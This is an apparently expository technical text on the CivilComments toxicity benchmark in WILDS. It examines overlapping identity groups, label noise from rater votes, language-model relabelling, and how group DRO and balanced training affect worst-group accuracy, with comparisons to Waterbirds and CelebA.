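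For 450,000 of the comments, raters also recorded the identities mentioned. They answered questions such as which genders or races a comment refers to, choosing from fixed lists with more than twenty identities in all. Human readers can catch references that a search for identity words would miss, such as one to same-sex marriage. Borkan and colleagues used models to preselect some of these comments so that raters would see identities often, which probably makes identity mentions more common in the 450,000 than they were on the platform in general.

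The benchmark version has 448,000 comments and comes from *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets for testing models on data that differ from their training data. At least ten crowdworkers rated each comment, and the toxicity and identity labels record the majority's answer. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that toxicity is subjective.

The training, validation and test sets contain 269,038, 45,180 and 133,782 comments. Each article was randomly assigned to one set along with all its comments. Comments under one article tend to discuss the same people and events, so a model trained on some of them would have an advantage on the rest. To measure small groups more precisely, articles from the original training set were added to the test set, tripling its size. The groups appear in similar proportions in all three sets, unlike in Waterbirds, so a low worst-group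 accuracy can't come from a change in the mix of comments between training and test.

### Sixteen overlapping groups

Koh and colleagues reduced the raters' lists to eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. "LGBTQ" merges five of the original options, and "other religions" merges Jewish, Hindu, Buddhist, atheist and other religion. The merged groups are large enough to measure, but they can hide differences. In Borkan and colleagues' tests, "Jewish" was among the identities for which Perspective's scores were most skewed towards toxicity, but WILDS groups those comments with comments about Buddhists and atheists. A few of the raters' options, including Latino and mental illness, have no group of their own.

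Each group contains the comments that mention a particular identity and have a particular label, so the eight identities and two labels make 16 groups.

One of the examples in *WILDS* is "What do Black and LGBT people have to do with bicycle licensing?" Raters did not consider it toxic, so it belongs to two groups: non-toxic comments that mention Black people and non-toxic comments that mention LGBTQ people. Flagging it as toxic lowers a model's accuracy on both groups. Another example tells another commenter, with an abbreviated swear word, to learn to write a coherent sentence. It is toxic but mentions no identity, so it belongs to none of the sixteen groups, and misclassifying it lowers only the average accuracy.

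Identity labels depend on what a comment says, not on who wrote it. A comment that praises someone's father counts as mentioning "male" even if a woman wrote it.

The sizes of the sixteen groups in the test set add up to 71,854, but some comments belong to more than one group and are counted more than once. Since the test set has 133,782 comments, more than 46% of them belong to no group.

### How an identity can become a cue

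The table gives the number of test comments that mention each identity, and the share of them that are toxic.

| Identity mentioned | Non-toxic comments | Toxic comments | Share toxic | Non-toxic comments per toxic one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 3,335 | 1,537 | 31.5% | 2.2 |
| White | 5,723 | 2,246 | 28.2% | 2.5 |
| LGBTQ | 3,210 | 1,216 | 27.5% | 2.6 |
| Muslim | 5,355 | 1,627 | 23.3% | 3.3 |
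| Male | 12,092 | 2,203 | 15.4% | 5.5 |
| Other religions | 2,980 | 520 | 14.9% | 5.7 |
| Female | 14,179 | 2,270 | 13.8% | 6.2 |
| Christian | 12,101 | 1,260 | 9.4% | 9.6 |

Seven of the eight rates are well above the 8% rate across all 1.8 million comments. The high rate for "White" may partly reflect arguments about race that mention both Black and White people.

Borkan and colleagues argue that a model trained on such data learns the simplest associations that predict the label. If comments that mention gay people are toxic more often than others, the model treats the word "gay" as evidence of toxicity and flags harmless comments that contain it.

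Using the cue this way can reduce the total number of errors. As with hair colour in CelebA, the evidence an error-minimizing classifier needs is proportional to the ratio of the two classes, shown in the last column of the table. It needs more than four times as much evidence to flag a comment about Christians as to flag one about Black people. The corresponding difference between men and women in CelebA was fifteenfold, so an identity mention is a weaker cue than gender is in CelebA. Non-toxic is also the better guess for every identity based on the mention alone.

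The best evidence for the mechanism comes from Borkan and colleagues' tests of Perspective. They built 77,000 simple sentences from templates, half clearly toxic and half clearly harmless, each with one of fifty identity terms. They estimated how often a toxic sentence without a given term scored higher than a harmless sentence with it. Random scores would give 50%. An early version of Perspective got 43% for "homosexual", 57% for "gay" and 67% for "lesbian". But among sentences that all contained "homosexual", the toxic ones scored higher 98% of the time. The model could evidently recognize toxic sentences, and the word raised its score for toxic and harmless sentences alike.

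The Perspective team trained a later version with additional harmless examples for certain identity words, and it scored 91%, 84% and 98% on the same three terms. On real comments, the gains appeared mostly in short comments, where the team had added the most examples. Results for identities with no added examples, such as Black and Asian, did not improve. This pattern strongly suggests that the imbalance in the training data caused at least part of the bias. Perspective was not trained on the WILDS comments, though, so a model trained on WILDS may behave differently.

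### Errors in both directions

Models trained in the standard way on the WILDS comments mostly make the opposite error and miss toxic comments. Koh and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, to an average accuracy of 92.2%. It did worst on toxic comments that mention other religions, identifying 57.4% of them. Worst-group accuracy averaged 56.0% over five training runs, presumably lower because the worst group varied between runs.

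A likely cause of these errors is that toxic comments are rare, so the model rarely predicts "toxic". This fits Yang and colleagues' view of CivilComments as a case of imbalance. A cue that pushes the model towards "toxic" can't explain the errors, because it should make toxic comments that mention an identity easier to catch.

To correct for the rarity of toxic comments, Koh and colleagues trained models with group DRO on just two groups, toxic and non-toxic comments, so that each model had to do about equally well on both. The average worst-group accuracy over the sixteen groups rose to 69.1%, and the pattern of accuracies across the groups changed. The table gives these models' accuracy on each group, with the identities in order of toxicity rate.

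| Identity mentioned | Share toxic | Accuracy on non-toxic comments | Accuracy on toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 31.5% | 72.2% | 79.6% |
| White | 28.2% | 73.4% | 78.8% |
| LGBTQ | 27.5% | 76.0% | 73.7% |
| Muslim | 23.3% | 80.7% | 72.1% |
| Male | 15.4% | 88.4% | 75.1% |
| Other religions | 14.9% | 87.4% | 72.0% |
| Female | 13.8% | 90.0% | 73.7% |
| Christian | 9.4% | 92.6% | 69.2% |

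Accuracy on non-toxic comments falls almost steadily as the toxicity rate rises. These models wrongly flagged 28% of the non-toxic comments about Black people and 7% of those about Christians. On toxic comments, accuracy tends to rise with the toxicity rate, though this trend is weaker. The models missed 31% of the toxic comments about Christians and 20% of those about Black people. A model would make these errors if it treated some identities as evidence of toxicity and others as evidence against it.

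Differences in difficulty between groups could also produce it. Harmless comments about race may discuss racism or quote insults more often than harmless comments about Christians, and raters may disagree about them more. Koh and colleagues considered training a model on each identity's comments alone to estimate how hard each group is, but some groups are too small. Comments about Black people, for example, make up less than 4% of the training set.

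The nearest equivalent to the matched birds of Waterbirds would be to swap the identity mentioned in a real comment and check whether the prediction changes. This would not work for every comment, since a stereotype about one group often makes no sense for another.

The lowest of the sixteen accuracies is 69.2%, for toxic comments about Christians. Three other groups, including harmless comments about Black people, are within about three points of it. The 95% margin is about ±2.5 points for the lowest group, which has 1,260 test comments, and ±3.9 for the 520 toxic comments about other religions. So it is uncertain which group has the lowest true accuracy, and the minimum alone doesn't show whether the model mainly flags harmless comments or misses toxic ones.

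The score also depends on the threshold, the level of predicted toxicity above which the model flags a comment. A lower threshold catches more toxic comments but also flags more harmless ones, so Borkan and colleagues recommended measures that compare scores across all thresholds, like the percentages for "gay" and "lesbian". Koh and colleagues replaced these with worst-group accuracy, partly for simplicity and partly because such measures can assume a separate threshold for each identity. Their objection is reasonable, since a moderator usually applies a single threshold to all comments. But changing the threshold, without retraining the model, could probably produce part of the 13-point gain over standard training.

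### The same model under other groupings

Published papers divide the comments in at least three other ways. For each one, the table shows where the bicycle comment falls and what the models trained on two groups would score.

| Grouping | Number of groups | Groups that contain the bicycle comment | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each identity × label (WILDS) | 16, overlapping | Non-toxic and Black; non-toxic and LGBTQ | 69.2% |
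| Each identity, labels pooled | 8, overlapping | Black; LGBTQ | 74.5% |
| Any identity or none × label | 4 | Non-toxic with an identity | At most about 75% |
| Black or not × label | 4 | Non-toxic and Black | At most 72.2% |

All four figures describe the same predictions. The 74.5% is the accuracy on all comments that mention Black people, an average of the accuracies on the toxic and non-toxic ones, weighted by the number of each. The figure of about 75% averages the eight accuracies on toxic comments in the same way. It is approximate because comments that mention several identities are counted several times. It is also an upper limit, because Koh and colleagues don't report accuracy on comments that mention no identity, and that accuracy could be lower.

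The choice of grouping alone can change the score by five points or more. The coarse four-group version pools toxic comments about Christians, where the model does badly, with those about Black and White people, where it does better. In Koh and colleagues' results, the best of seven training methods scored 70.0% on the sixteen groups, only 0.8 points more than a model trained by sampling toxic and non-toxic comments equally often. A score of 74% on the four groups is therefore not evidence of improvement over 70% on the sixteen.

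Pooling toxic and non-toxic comments is riskier still. A classifier that never flags anything is right on every non-toxic comment, so its lowest accuracy across the eight identities is 68.5%, the share of comments about Black people that are non-toxic. With the sixteen groups, its worst-group accuracy would be zero, because it misses every toxic comment. Koh and colleagues split the groups by label for a related reason. Two identities could have equal accuracy even though the model wrongly flags harmless comments about one and misses toxic comments about the other.

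These versions are easy to mix up. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (2022) describes its CivilComments measure as the worst accuracy among eight subpopulations, but compares its models with worst-group scores from *WILDS*, which are computed over sixteen groups. If the paper did use eight groups, the comparison is invalid, because a model that labels every comment non-toxic would roughly match the best WILDS scores. The team may instead have run the standard sixteen-group evaluation and described it loosely.

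In *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2023) write that CivilComments has sixteen groups for each of the eight identities, which would make 128. Their appendix gives the correct total, sixteen.

*Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) still uses the sixteen-group version. It reports the minimum over those groups and defines membership as an identity value above zero. With the yes-or-no labels in WILDS, this is the same as a majority vote. Applied to raw vote shares, it would instead put a comment into a group if even one rater saw the identity in it.

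"Any identity" has two meanings. Deng and colleagues describe it as any of the eight identities, whereas WILDS also has a ready-made label covering all the original options, including mental illness. A comment that mentions only depression therefore has an identity only under the WILDS label.

### Training with overlapping groups

The definition matters for training as well as scoring, because group DRO and reweighting need to know which group each example belongs to. Group DRO minimizes

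the sum over all g of q(g) × L(g),

where L(g) is the average loss of group g. The weights q(g) add up to one, and the method shifts them towards the groups with the highest loss. In a typical statement of this objective, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, define each group as a pair of one label and one domain, such as a background. A waterbird on land fits one such pair, but the bicycle comment fits two.

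Nothing in the formula prevents a comment from counting towards two values of L(g). The difficulty is the weight that each comment then receives in training. If group g has n(g) comments, a comment's total weight is

the sum of q(g) / n(g) over the groups that contain it.

With equal weights q(g) and the test set's group sizes, the bicycle comment gets about seven times the weight of a harmless comment that mentions only Christians, because it belongs to two groups, both small. Comments that mention no identity get no weight, so training would leave out at least 46% of the data, including ordinary insults that could help the network learn what makes a comment toxic.

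Overlap also breaks an assumption behind the theory. Qiao and colleagues, for instance, treat the data as a mixture of groups whose shares add up to 100%, so any change in the population is a change in those shares. But the shares of the sixteen groups in the test set add up to 54%.

Koh and colleagues therefore trained their baselines on groups that don't overlap and kept the sixteen groups for scoring. They used a two-group version and also a four-group version, which divided comments by label and by whether the comment mentions Black people. They chose this division because the two-group models had wrongly flagged harmless comments about Black people most often. The four methods trained on the four groups scored between 65.6% and 70.0%, about the same as before. Accuracy rose slightly on comments that mention Black people but fell on some other groups, such as harmless comments about LGBTQ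 people.

Other teams, including Liu and colleagues, divided the comments by toxicity and by whether they mention any identity, which gives four groups. Deng and colleagues say that earlier work chose four groups to save computation. This grouping covers every identity, but a network can lower its loss on toxic comments that mention an identity mainly by doing better on the identities mentioned most often, much as a network trained on CelebA grouped by lipstick can do better on women.

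The finest division uses every combination of the label and the eight identities, which gives 2^9 = 512 groups. The bicycle comment then belongs to only one group, the non-toxic comments that mention Black and LGBTQ people and none of the other six identities. Koh and colleagues tried group DRO on all 512 groups, and it did about as well as their other group DRO models. Deng and colleagues explain that having many groups makes group DRO harder to train, because it computes a loss for each group in every batch (the small set of examples used for one update). Koh and colleagues used batches of sixteen comments, so each batch could include comments from at most sixteen of the 512 groups.

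PDE, Deng and colleagues' own method, uses the 512 groups only to choose the balanced set it begins training on. It takes at most 150 comments from each group, because many groups are empty or nearly so. The set has 13,705 comments, so at most 91 groups can have supplied the full 150. This set is not a reliable substitute for the full data. When Deng and colleagues trained on it alone, worst-group accuracy was 64.7%. The standard deviation between runs was 7.8 points, compared with 2.3 for the same procedure on Waterbirds and 1.9 on CelebA.

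A model could be equally accurate on all sixteen groups and still do badly on comments that mention both Black and LGBTQ people, since these comments are only part of each group. Koh and colleagues warn of this, but say the dataset has too few such comments to estimate accuracy on them. They suggest generating test comments from templates instead.

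## How far the toxicity labels in CivilComments can be trusted

The toxicity labels in CivilComments, which models are scored against, come from rater votes. A comment counts as toxic if at least half of its raters marked it "Toxic" or "Very Toxic". The label records only the yes-or-no result, so a comment that half its raters marked toxic gets the same label as one that all of them did.

### Close votes

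Suppose 40% of people would call a certain comment toxic. Most people wouldn't, so "non-toxic" is the better label, but ten random raters will still cast five or more toxic votes about 37% of the time. If a share p of people would call a comment toxic and n raters see it, the chance of a toxic label is

the sum, over every k from n/2 to n, of C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k raters out of n. The table gives this chance for panels of four and ten.

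| Share of people who would call the comment toxic | Chance of a toxic label, four raters | Chance of a toxic label, ten raters |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 18% | 3% |
| 40% | 52% | 37% |
| 60% | 82% | 83% |
| 80% | 97% | 99% |

Small panels are unreliable on comments that only a minority finds toxic, partly because a tie counts as toxic. Koh and colleagues write that at least ten people rated each comment in the benchmark. But Yue and Vance (2026) found in *"You" Is Not Toxic* that 66% of the 1.25 million Civil Comments posts they studied had exactly four raters. Most of those posts never received identity labels, so the benchmark's comments may have had larger panels. Judging by the votes, raters seem to have been added when the first four disagreed, which would make close calls more reliable than the four-rater column implies.

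Yue and Vance also picked one rater at random for each comment and compared that rater's vote with the majority vote of the others. When the majority called the comment toxic, the single rater agreed 59.5% of the time. When the majority called it non-toxic, the single rater called it toxic 6.5% of the time. Because non-toxic comments are much more common, when a single rater calls a comment toxic, the majority of the others agrees only about four times in ten.

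The 59.5% is also an estimate of the average share of people who would call a toxic-labelled comment toxic. This narrow majority is compatible with very different noise ceilings. If every toxic-labelled comment had 60% support, a classifier that always predicted the majority opinion would match all of the labels. If half of the comments had 80% support and half had 40%, the same classifier would match only half of the labels.

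Mislabeled examples from a common class can make up a large part of a rare one, as with blond men in CelebA. Suppose 20% of people would call any given comment in a tenth of the dataset toxic, and four raters label each of these comments. Then 1.8% of all comments would get a toxic label by chance, which is nearly a quarter of the 8% that have one.

Raters also saw each comment alone, without the article or the comment it replied to. Xenos and colleagues had five new raters label Civil Comments replies with the parent comment shown. Of the 9,903 of these replies that Yue and Vance analysed, the new raters called 1.2% toxic, against 7.2% for the original raters. The new raters did not call toxic at least five in six of the replies originally labelled toxic. Because they were different people, the parent comment may not explain the whole drop. The missing context makes a high score weaker evidence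 about moderating real conversations, though it doesn't make the test unfair, since a model trained on the benchmark also sees each comment alone.

### Who the raters are

The calculation above treats raters as random draws from one population, but a panel's makeup can also affect the label. Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* with 25,500 Civil Comments posts. A third mentioned African Americans, a third LGBTQ people, and a third neither. The raters were Americans aged 18 to 35 in three pools. One pool identified as African American, one as LGBTQ, and the control pool as neither. Each pool rated every comment five times, for a total of 382,500 ratings.

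The average differences were small. The odds of a more toxic rating were about 4.5% higher in the LGBTQ pool than in the control pool. If 40% of the control pool would call a comment toxic, about 41% of the LGBTQ pool would, and the chance that ten raters would give it a toxic label rises from 37% to about 39%. The African American pool did not differ significantly from the control pool on toxicity. Its odds of seeing a threat were 40% higher and its odds of seeing an identity attack were 6% higher, but it was less likely to see insults.

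*Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023) reports that both groups in Goyal and colleagues' study found the comments more toxic than the control pool did. The study's results support this only for the LGBTQ pool.

The differences on single comments are larger, and they go in both directions. On a four-point scale, the African American pool's average rating differed from the control pool's by at least one point on 12.4% of the comments, and the LGBTQ pool's did so on 12.5%. In one of the most disputed comments, the writer expresses fear for gay family members. Four of the five control raters called it toxic, and none of the LGBTQ raters did. In another, the writer points out that a killer was black and the victims white. All five African American raters called it toxic, and no control rater did.

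Some of this disagreement must be due to chance, because two groups of five raters from the same population would also differ. If individual ratings of a disputed comment have a standard deviation of one point, the two groups' averages will be at least a point apart about 11% of the time. Many comments get nearly unanimous ratings, so chance probably doesn't account for the whole 12%. Goyal and colleagues released every individual rating, so anyone could estimate the effect of chance by shuffling each comment's fifteen ratings among the three pools and counting the disagreements again.

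Comments that mention an identity made up 71% of the comments with large disagreements and about 49% of those with none. The benchmark's sixteen groups consist entirely of such comments, so their labels are probably less reliable than average. This holds whether the disagreement comes from the raters' identities or from the comments being harder to judge.

Studies of other data find larger effects of raters' beliefs. For *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked politically diverse participants to rate posts that contained anti-Black language, African American English or vulgarity. More conservative participants, and those who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to call anti-Black posts toxic and more likely to call posts in African American English toxic. Goyal and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Sap and colleagues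 prompted annotators to think about dialect and race, and found that their different understandings of the same word could lead to racial bias in hate-speech models. These studies show how toxicity labels can go wrong, but neither used Civil Comments, so they don't show how often its labels do.

Goyal and colleagues also trained a BERT language model on each pool's labels and measured how often it scored a toxic comment above a harmless one. On the Civil Comments test data, the result was 90.3% for the control pool's model, 86.9% for the LGBTQ pool's and 91.4% for the African American pool's. On HateCheck, another hate-speech test set, the order reversed, with 79.2% for the LGBTQ pool's model, 74.6% for the control pool's and 70.9% for the African American pool's. The LGBTQ pool's model may have scored lower on Civil Comments simply because it learned a different standard from the one behind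 the test labels.

The choice of raters also changed how the models treated identity words. In simple test sentences, the LGBTQ pool's model was less likely than the control pool's to rank harmless sentences with "queer", "homosexual" or "Muslim" as more toxic than toxic sentences without them. The African American pool's model did better than the control pool's on "Muslim" but worse on "gay" and "queer". Some of a model's apparent reliance on a word may therefore come from the raters who labelled its training data.

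### Relabelling with language models

The evidence suggests that relabeling the comments with a language model, though cheap, would replace one kind of error with another. Yue and Vance gave seven language models nearly the same four-level question that the crowd had answered. Claude Haiku 5.5 labeled 22.3% of the comments toxic, about three times the crowd's 7.6%, but it missed 35% of the comments that the crowd had labeled toxic.

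Yue and Vance measure agreement with the crowd's labels using Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Haiku scored 0.25, while a single human rater scored 0.43 against the majority of the others. When the models had to flag the same number of comments as the crowd, the best, Claude Sonnet 5.5, reached 0.33. Some ordinary classifiers trained on Civil Comments labels scored 0.71, but their training data may have included many of the same comments.

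Much of the models' disagreement with the crowd came from second-person words such as "you". Among comments that the crowd called non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12% of those with no second-person words and 51% of those with four or more. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%, respectively. The pattern was just as strong in comments that no rater had voted toxic or marked with a subtype such as insult. To test whether the word itself was responsible, Yue and Vance changed "you" to "they" in a sample of clearly non-toxic replies, and Haiku's flag rate fell from 28.4% to 19.5%.

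Labels from such a model would contain a new correlation between the word "you" and toxicity, and a classifier trained on them would probably learn it. Giving the model more context doesn't fix the problem either. Human raters found much less toxicity when they could see the parent comment, but Haiku flagged 31% of replies when given the parent.

Another option is to score models against the crowd's votes instead of a yes-or-no label. A prediction of "toxic" on a comment with 60% toxic votes would then count as 0.6 correct. Even a model that flagged every toxic-labelled comment would score only about 60% on them, because Yue and Vance's figures imply that this is the average share of toxic votes they received. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey, describes a related method called disagreement deconvolution, which re-estimates a model's performance after allowing for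 variation between annotators.

There seem to be no published worst-group accuracies for CivilComments under either kind of scoring. Jo and colleagues (2026) tested methods on deliberately flipped labels, but their main noise experiments cover only Waterbirds and CelebA. For CivilComments they report results on the standard labels, where the best of the eleven methods they compare with ERM reaches a worst-group accuracy of 72.9%.

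### The identity labels

The identity labels are also majority votes, so a comment that 40% of people would see as mentioning an identity has the same kind of uncertain label as a comment that 40% would call toxic.

Raters saw each comment without its article or thread. If a story is about a mosque and a commenter writes that "they" should go home, a reader of the site knows who is meant, but a rater may not. The labels probably miss many such references. Some researchers apply a stricter standard, for this reason or others. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) uses only comments in which at least 80% of the raters saw a reference to the identity.

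Wrong identity labels do less direct harm than wrong toxicity labels, because they move comments into or out of a group but don't turn correct predictions into errors. They can still distort a group's accuracy if the comments they leave out are unusually hard to classify. Comments that refer to the group indirectly are a likely example, since a classifier also has to work out who "they" refers to.

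### Whether the correlation is spurious

In Borkan and colleagues' data, 28.4% of comments that mention gay people are labeled toxic, compared with 8.0% of all comments. If the labels are right, such a mention is evidence that a comment is toxic, raising the odds from 0.08/0.92 to 0.284/0.716, a factor of about 4.6.

If the rest of a comment suggests a 5% chance that it is toxic, a mention of gay people would raise the chance to 19%, assuming the mention is independent of the other evidence. A classifier that minimizes errors still wouldn't flag the comment. If the rest suggests a 20% chance, the mention would raise it to 53%, and the classifier would flag the comment. So a classifier could use the evidence correctly and still wrongly flag many harmless comments about gay people. The independence assumption doesn't hold for real comments, because the mention adds less information when the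 comment also contains an insult.

Whether this makes the correlation spurious depends on the definition. Mentioning gay people doesn't make a comment rude, so the correlation is spurious if the term covers any feature that isn't core. If the correlation must instead change between training and test data, it is not spurious in WILDS, because the groups appear in similar proportions in both. A moderator of a forum for gay people would face such a change, since most mentions there would be friendly.

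The correlation also has more than one source. People do attack gay people online, and the part of the link that comes from those attacks is legitimate evidence. But comments that mention heterosexual people are toxic 22.8% of the time, almost as often as those that mention gay people, though there are only 1,291 of them. Heated arguments about sexuality, which mention both groups, probably explain this better than attacks on heterosexuals do. Some of the link may also come from raters who react to the identity word itself, as the control raters may have done with the comment about gay relatives.

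Random voting errors, however, make a real association look weaker. In Yue and Vance's data, when a single rater supplies each label, a reply to a toxic comment is 1.63 times as likely to be toxic as a reply to a non-toxic one. The ratio rises to 2.39 with all the raters and to an estimated 2.82 with an unlimited number. Identity mentions may likewise be more strongly related to what most people would call toxic than to the labels.

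### Swapping the identity word

Changing only the word is a more direct way to measure a model's reliance on it. Borkan and colleagues' template sentences do this by repeating each template with many identity terms. The table shows how often a harmless sentence with the term got a higher toxicity score than a harmless sentence without it. For a model that ignored the term, the figure would be about 50%.

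| Term | Early version of Perspective | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 100% | 95% |
| gay | 98% | 97% |
| lesbian | 97% | 91% |
| transgender | 91% | 82% |
| black | 76% | 82% |
| straight | 24% | 33% |

The later version still reacted to these words. It now scored most harmless sentences about gay people below the toxic sentences, but still near the top of the harmless range. With simple sentences, a moderator could choose a threshold that separates harmless from toxic. Raised scores like these affect worst-group accuracy only if they push comments over the threshold, so a model can rely on an identity word without losing accuracy.

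The early version of the model separated toxic from harmless comments almost perfectly in the templates, where nobody disputes the labels. But among real short comments that mention gay people, its scores for toxic and harmless comments overlapped almost entirely. The mention alone can't explain the overlap, because both kinds of comment contain it. Evidently the model had trouble judging the rest of the comment, or the labels were inconsistent.

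Swapping words in real comments would come closer to the benchmark, but the swap may change the correct label. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2018) points out that toxicity can rightly change when a comment uses a stereotype about one group or attacks an especially vulnerable one. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* tries to avoid this problem by starting only from Civil Comments posts that at most 10% of raters called toxic. It generates versions without the original identity and asks people whether each is fluent and should keep its label. This covers harmless comments, where reliance on identity words causes false alarms, but not the toxic comments that models miss.

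Comparing comments without swapping the word in question can easily overstate how much a classifier relies on that word. Yue and Vance report that some classifiers wrongly flag comments that mention an identity up to 3.6 times as often as expected from the crowd's labels, judging by other comments, but comments that mention an identity may also be harder to classify. In their experiments with "you", when Haiku could see the parent comment, comparing only comments with the same number of second-person words removed most of the rise in false alarms deeper in a thread. Changing the words themselves removed only a quarter of the apparent rise in toxicity. The rest came from whatever goes along with the words, such as an argument between two people.

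### How much of the deficit comes from each

Koh and colleagues recovered about 13 points of the deficit with balanced training, which corrected for the rarity of toxic comments. The table roughly splits the remaining errors by comparing groups with the same label, for the two kinds of comment on which the balanced models did worst relative to other identities.

| | Toxic comments about Christians | Harmless comments about Black people |
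|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 30.8% | 27.8% |
| Lowest error rate for any identity with the same label | 20.4% | 7.4% |
| Difference between identities | 10.4 points | 20.4 points |
| How often a single rater disagrees with the majority (all comments) | 40.5% | 6.5% |

About two thirds of the error on toxic comments appears even in the group with the lowest error rate, so differences in how the model treats identities can't explain that part. Treating "Christian" as a sign that a comment is harmless could explain at most 10 of the 31 points of error. Even 10 is probably an overestimate, because the comparison group is toxic comments about Black people, where the mention of identity probably helps the model detect toxicity. Disputed labels are the most likely cause of much of the remaining error. The balanced models miss fewer of these comments than a single human rater does, but they also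 raise more false alarms.

Up to 20 of the 28 points of error on harmless comments about Black people could come from reliance on identity, and disputed labels probably explain less. The error rate on harmless comments about Christians is close to the 6.5% at which a single rater disagrees with the others. Voting errors alone seem unlikely to make the rate almost four times as high for comments about Black people. But harmless comments about race may include more close votes, so 20 points is an upper limit.

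## What standard training learns on the three datasets

On Waterbirds and CelebA, a network trained with ERM fits nearly every rare example in the training set but fails on many new ones. Sagawa and colleagues showed this in 2019 by comparing ERM with group DRO on the same images. Later evidence from these two datasets mostly suggests that the network does learn features of the bird or the hair but gives them too little weight.

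### Fitting the rare examples without learning from them

Group DRO looks for the network weights θ that achieve

the minimum over θ of the maximum over g of L(g),

where L(g) is again the average loss of group g. This is the weighted sum of group losses given for CivilComments, with all the weight on the group with the highest loss. Jumping from one group to another at every step makes training unstable, so Sagawa and colleagues shift the weights gradually. At each step, their algorithm multiplies a group's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with the group's current loss, and rescales the weights so that they add up to one. It then updates the network, scaling each example's gradient by the weight of its group. This takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

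They trained networks in three ways: with the usual settings until the training loss was close to zero, with a much stronger ℓ2 penalty, and with early stopping after a few passes through the data. The table gives the worst-group accuracy on the training and test images.

| Setting | Dataset | ERM, training | ERM, test | Group DRO, training | Group DRO, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | Waterbirds | 100.0% | 60.0% | 100.0% | 76.9% |
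| Usual settings | CelebA | 99.9% | 41.1% | 100.0% | 41.1% |
| Strong ℓ2 penalty | Waterbirds | 35.7% | 21.3% | 97.5% | 84.6% |
| Strong ℓ2 penalty | CelebA | 40.4% | 37.8% | 93.4% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 7.1% | 6.7% | 74.2% | 86.0% |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 14.2% | 25.0% | 85.1% | 88.3% |

With the usual settings, ERM's average test accuracy was 97.3% on Waterbirds and 94.8% on CelebA, which gave little indication of poor accuracy on some groups. Group DRO did no better than ERM on CelebA, because once every training example has a loss near zero, group DRO has almost no worst-group loss left to reduce. The network had fitted the blond men in the training set without learning to recognize other blond men.

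Sagawa and colleagues conclude that group DRO brings no improvement in this regime, but their Waterbirds figures don't quite fit that conclusion. The gap between 60.0% and 76.9% is far too large to be sampling error from a test set of 642 images, though differences between training runs could explain part of it. Group DRO may also change what the network learns early in training, before the losses vanish.

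Regularization helps group DRO by preventing the network from fitting every training example. The stronger ℓ2 penalty was ten thousand times the default on Waterbirds and a thousand times the default on CelebA. When the network can't fit every example, the objective determines which ones it gets wrong. ERM minimizes the average loss, which the rare group's 56 images hardly affect, so regularization lowered ERM's worst-group accuracy. Group DRO loses some accuracy on the common groups instead.

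The gap between training and test accuracy was still larger for small groups than for large ones, so they also tried minimizing

the maximum over g of (L(g) + C / sqrt(n(g))),

where n(g) is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant that the researcher chooses. With C = 2, which worked best on Waterbirds, the extra term is 0.27 for waterbirds on land and 0.03 for landbirds on land. The network therefore has to reach a lower training loss on the smaller group, which leaves a margin for what it will lose on new images. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA. When C was 4, the correction overshot, and the network did better on waterbirds on land than on landbirds on land.

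### Stronger baselines

The worst-group accuracy of standard training (ERM) depends on how well researchers tune it. When Sagawa and colleagues chose the regularization penalty and stopping point by worst-group accuracy on the validation set, ERM reached 63.7% on Waterbirds and 47.8% on CelebA, only a few points more than without this tuning. Other teams have reported up to 74.9% on Waterbirds. Published ERM scores on CelebA range from 40.3%, in a table of earlier results, to 62.6%, from Yang and colleagues.

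Balancing the groups closes much more of the gap. In the same 2019 comparison, a network trained on images drawn equally often from each of the four groups scored 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA. Group DRO scored 91.4% and 88.9%, a lead of about two standard errors on Waterbirds and one and a half on CelebA.

In theory, fixed weights can't always do what group DRO does. Suppose there are two equally common groups and three possible networks. The first has a loss of 0 on group A and 1 on group B, the second has the reverse, and the third has 0.6 on both. Group DRO picks the third. Minimizing a weighted average never does, because the network that fails on the group with the smaller weight has an average loss of at most 0.5, which is less than 0.6. Sagawa and colleagues give a similar example and prove that suitable weights exist when the loss is convex, but the loss of a deep network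 is not convex. Their results on images suggest that the difference is small in practice.

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared the best methods of the time with simply balancing classes or groups, either by dropping examples from the larger ones or by giving more weight to the smaller ones. Balancing matched the best methods, trained faster and needed no extra settings. They also found that group labels matter much more for choosing among trained models than for training them, which agrees with the collapse Liu and colleagues saw when they tuned for average accuracy.

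Class balancing, which needs no group labels, helps more on CelebA than on Waterbirds. With early stopping, it scored 76.8% on CelebA, but its 74.5% on Waterbirds was no better than the best plain ERM results. Group balancing scores about 84% on CelebA, so class balancing achieves around four fifths of the gain over an ERM score of 47%, although its score varied by 7.7 points between runs. Much of ERM's failure on blond men seems to come from predicting blond too rarely, whatever the person's gender, as the calculation of evidence thresholds for CelebA would suggest. The part of the gain that only group balancing achieves is better evidence that ERM relies on gender.

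### Refitting the last layer

In 2022, Kirichenko and colleagues used last-layer retraining to test directly whether an ERM network represents the bird at all, which none of these scores measures.

The last layer of a ResNet-50 is a linear classifier. The rest of the network turns an image into 2,048 numbers, z(1) to z(2048), called features, and the last layer computes

score = w(1) × z(1) + … + w(2048) × z(2048) + b.

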